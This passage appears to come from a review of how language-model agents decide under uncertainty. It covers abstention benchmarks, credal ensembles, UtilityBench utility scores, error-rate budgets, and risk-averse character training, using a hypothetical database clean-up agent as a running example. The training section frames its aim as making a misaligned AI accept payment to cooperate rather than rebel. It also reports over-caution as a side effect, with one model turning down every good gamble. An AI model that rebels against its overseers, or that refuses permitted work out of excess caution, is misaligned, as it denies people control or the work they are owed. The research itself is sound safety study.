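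In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) found a similar difference in legal research. Ten models had to choose, from several options, the holding (legal ruling) for which a court was citing an earlier case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The six models that write text still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a holding in 30%.

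Jev's caution led it to reject all the holdings in 26% of the items that included the right one, while every text-writing model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the text-writing models, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices when no holding was right and at least 660 more needless rejections. Counting only those two errors, Jev is better if a wrong citation is more than about five or six times as bad as an unnecessary check by a lawyer. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this ratio and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations, a range that includes the threshold.

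Worst-case rules can have implied costs too. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a system that uses five fine-tuned versions of the same language model. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any version gives it is higher than the highest probability any version gives to a rival. Otherwise it lists the answers that remain plausible. The rule contains no explicit costs and no adjustable threshold.

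Maxmin expected utility, by comparison, includes a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses κ and abstaining scores 0, then under this rule the system answers when the lowest probability of being right is at least κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, the two rules made the same decision on all but 9 of 2,250 prompts. The system without an explicit penalty therefore almost always behaved as if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains.

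If an answer has only one rival, the rival's highest probability is 1 minus the answer's lowest, so the answer wins when its lowest probability is above one half, which is also the threshold when κ = 1. An answer can win below that threshold only if it has several rivals, and this rarely happened.

Manchingal and colleagues call this a neutral choice for a system that doesn't know the error costs. It may be reasonable for trivia questions, but it would be far from neutral for the clean-up. Destroying the records leaves the company with 1 − L, so if a failure loses as much as a success gains, L is 2. The agent would then run the clean-up even with a 49% chance of destroying the records.

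The explicit rule does adjust to an error cost when someone supplies one. On questions about short passages, raising the cost κ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the share of questions the Llama-based system answered from 54% to 16% and raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 93% to 100%.

### Accuracy and utility

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave 20 models 15,000 questions. Half have an answer that can be checked. The other half call for a refusal, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1, a wrong answer loses an amount L that differs from question to question, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. For a question that has an answer, a model should therefore respond when its chance of being right is at least

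(L − 2)/(1 + L).

The threshold is 50% when L = 5 and about 97% when L = 100. At L = 2, the median on this benchmark, the threshold is zero because a needless refusal is penalized as much as a mistake.

The overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible set of responses to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
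| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 1,060 more right answers than GPT-5, but it also answered about 1,290 more of the questions it should have refused. Each of those answers lost L and missed the point that a refusal would have earned. The final scores were almost equal, so a gain of 14 percentage points in accuracy produced no gain in utility. Gemini 3.6 Flash had nearly the same accuracy as GPT-5 but the highest score of all 20 models, because it refused far more of the questions it should have refused.

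The models in this comparison ran without extended reasoning. When Lei and colleagues turned reasoning on for four of them, all four answered more questions correctly but refused fewer of the questions they should have refused. The utility score rose from 0.699 to 0.732 for GPT-5.6 Luna at the highest setting, but fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5.

Four models were also tested with different prompts, and a simple hint about refusing raised the score of every one. A prompt that told the model to consider the potential risk of each question did better than the hint for only one model, so asking a model to think about consequences is a poor substitute for giving it the costs.

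The values of L come from AI judges. Models from several companies looked at four questions at a time and chose the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The researchers used a statistical model to turn these choices into a scale and set its median to 2. The values run from 0.07 to 104.7. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 people, which is reasonable support for the order of the questions.

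It is much weaker evidence for the sizes of the costs, because the judges, like the raters behind a reward model, only make comparisons. If the judges nearly always pick two mistakes as the most harmful in their groups, those mistakes get similar values of L, even if one would kill a single person and the other a million. The benchmark therefore can't show how models behave when a few errors are thousands of times as bad as the rest.

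The stakes in all the other tests are also lower than in the clean-up. For each test, the table gives the smallest chance of a costly error at which the right choice could change.

| Test | Highest relative cost of an error | Smallest chance of error that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Manchingal and colleagues | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Yamin and colleagues | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 1 in 21 |
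| Lei and colleagues | 104.7 | 1 in 35 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| The clean-up, near its break-even loss | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A model that treated every probability below 1 in 1,000 as zero would do no worse in any of the five tests, but in the clean-up it would give the disaster no weight.

### Limiting the error rate instead

If nobody can say how bad an error is, a company can limit how often it happens. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) studied this approach for automatic decisions such as whether to allow or block a message. The system blocks a message unless a model's harmfulness score is below a threshold. That threshold must keep the share of harmful messages among those allowed within a budget, such as 5%.

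The simplest method sets the score threshold equal to the error budget, which works if the scores are accurate probabilities. Across six data sets, several models and budgets from 5% to 50%, this method exceeded the budget in 42% of the settings where the result could be measured. In the worst case, the error rate was 73 percentage points over a budget of 5%. Choosing a threshold that had stayed within the budget on past data exceeded the budget in 52% of settings, though by smaller amounts.

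A statistical procedure called Learn Then Test did much better. It accepts a threshold only if separate test data provide strong evidence that the error rate is within the budget, and its thresholds exceeded the budget in 7.8% of settings. With a budget of 5%, however, it could approve a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and data set, and the system had to block everything in the other 37.

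Certifying a small budget takes a lot of data. At the confidence level that Messoudi and Mansar used, certifying a budget of 5% takes at least 45 test cases with no errors. To certify that at most 1 in 10,000 approved clean-ups destroys records, the company would need about 23,000 test runs without a disaster. If the company runs these tests on copies of its databases, the copies have to fail in the same way as the originals.

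The company can set the budget without estimating L, but the budget still reflects a view of how bad the loss is. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is far too strict if L is 50 and far too loose if L is 10 million. The budget also counts every failure equally, so the agent could stay within it while destroying the most valuable records.

### Training models to be averse to risk

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to value money and other resources by the utility function u(x) = −exp(−0.01x), with x in dollars. An agent with this utility takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. The training is meant to make an AI system with bad goals accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Unlike CVaR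 fine-tuning, it teaches a model to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt describes a risk-averse character. The risk aversion carried over to much larger sums. In the Gemma models it also carried over strongly to computing time, but only weakly to lives saved and to money belonging to a user. When the researchers changed the format of the choices, the best versions of the two Qwen models picked the intended option at least 90% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on sample choices. For Gemma, training on sample choices worked as well or better. As side effects, the larger Gemma model turned down good gambles on every item designed to detect excessive caution, and all four models became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, although their general abilities changed little.

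This training gives a model a curved utility function over known payoffs. Suppose the clean-up saves $1 and the loss is L dollars. An agent with this utility should choose HOLD once L exceeds about $460, whereas an agent that maximises expected money should do so only once L exceeds $10,000. The choice still depends on an estimate of L, and an estimate based on storage cost would still be misleading. If L is heavy-tailed with no cap, the agent never runs the clean-up, for the same reason as under the KL-robust formula.
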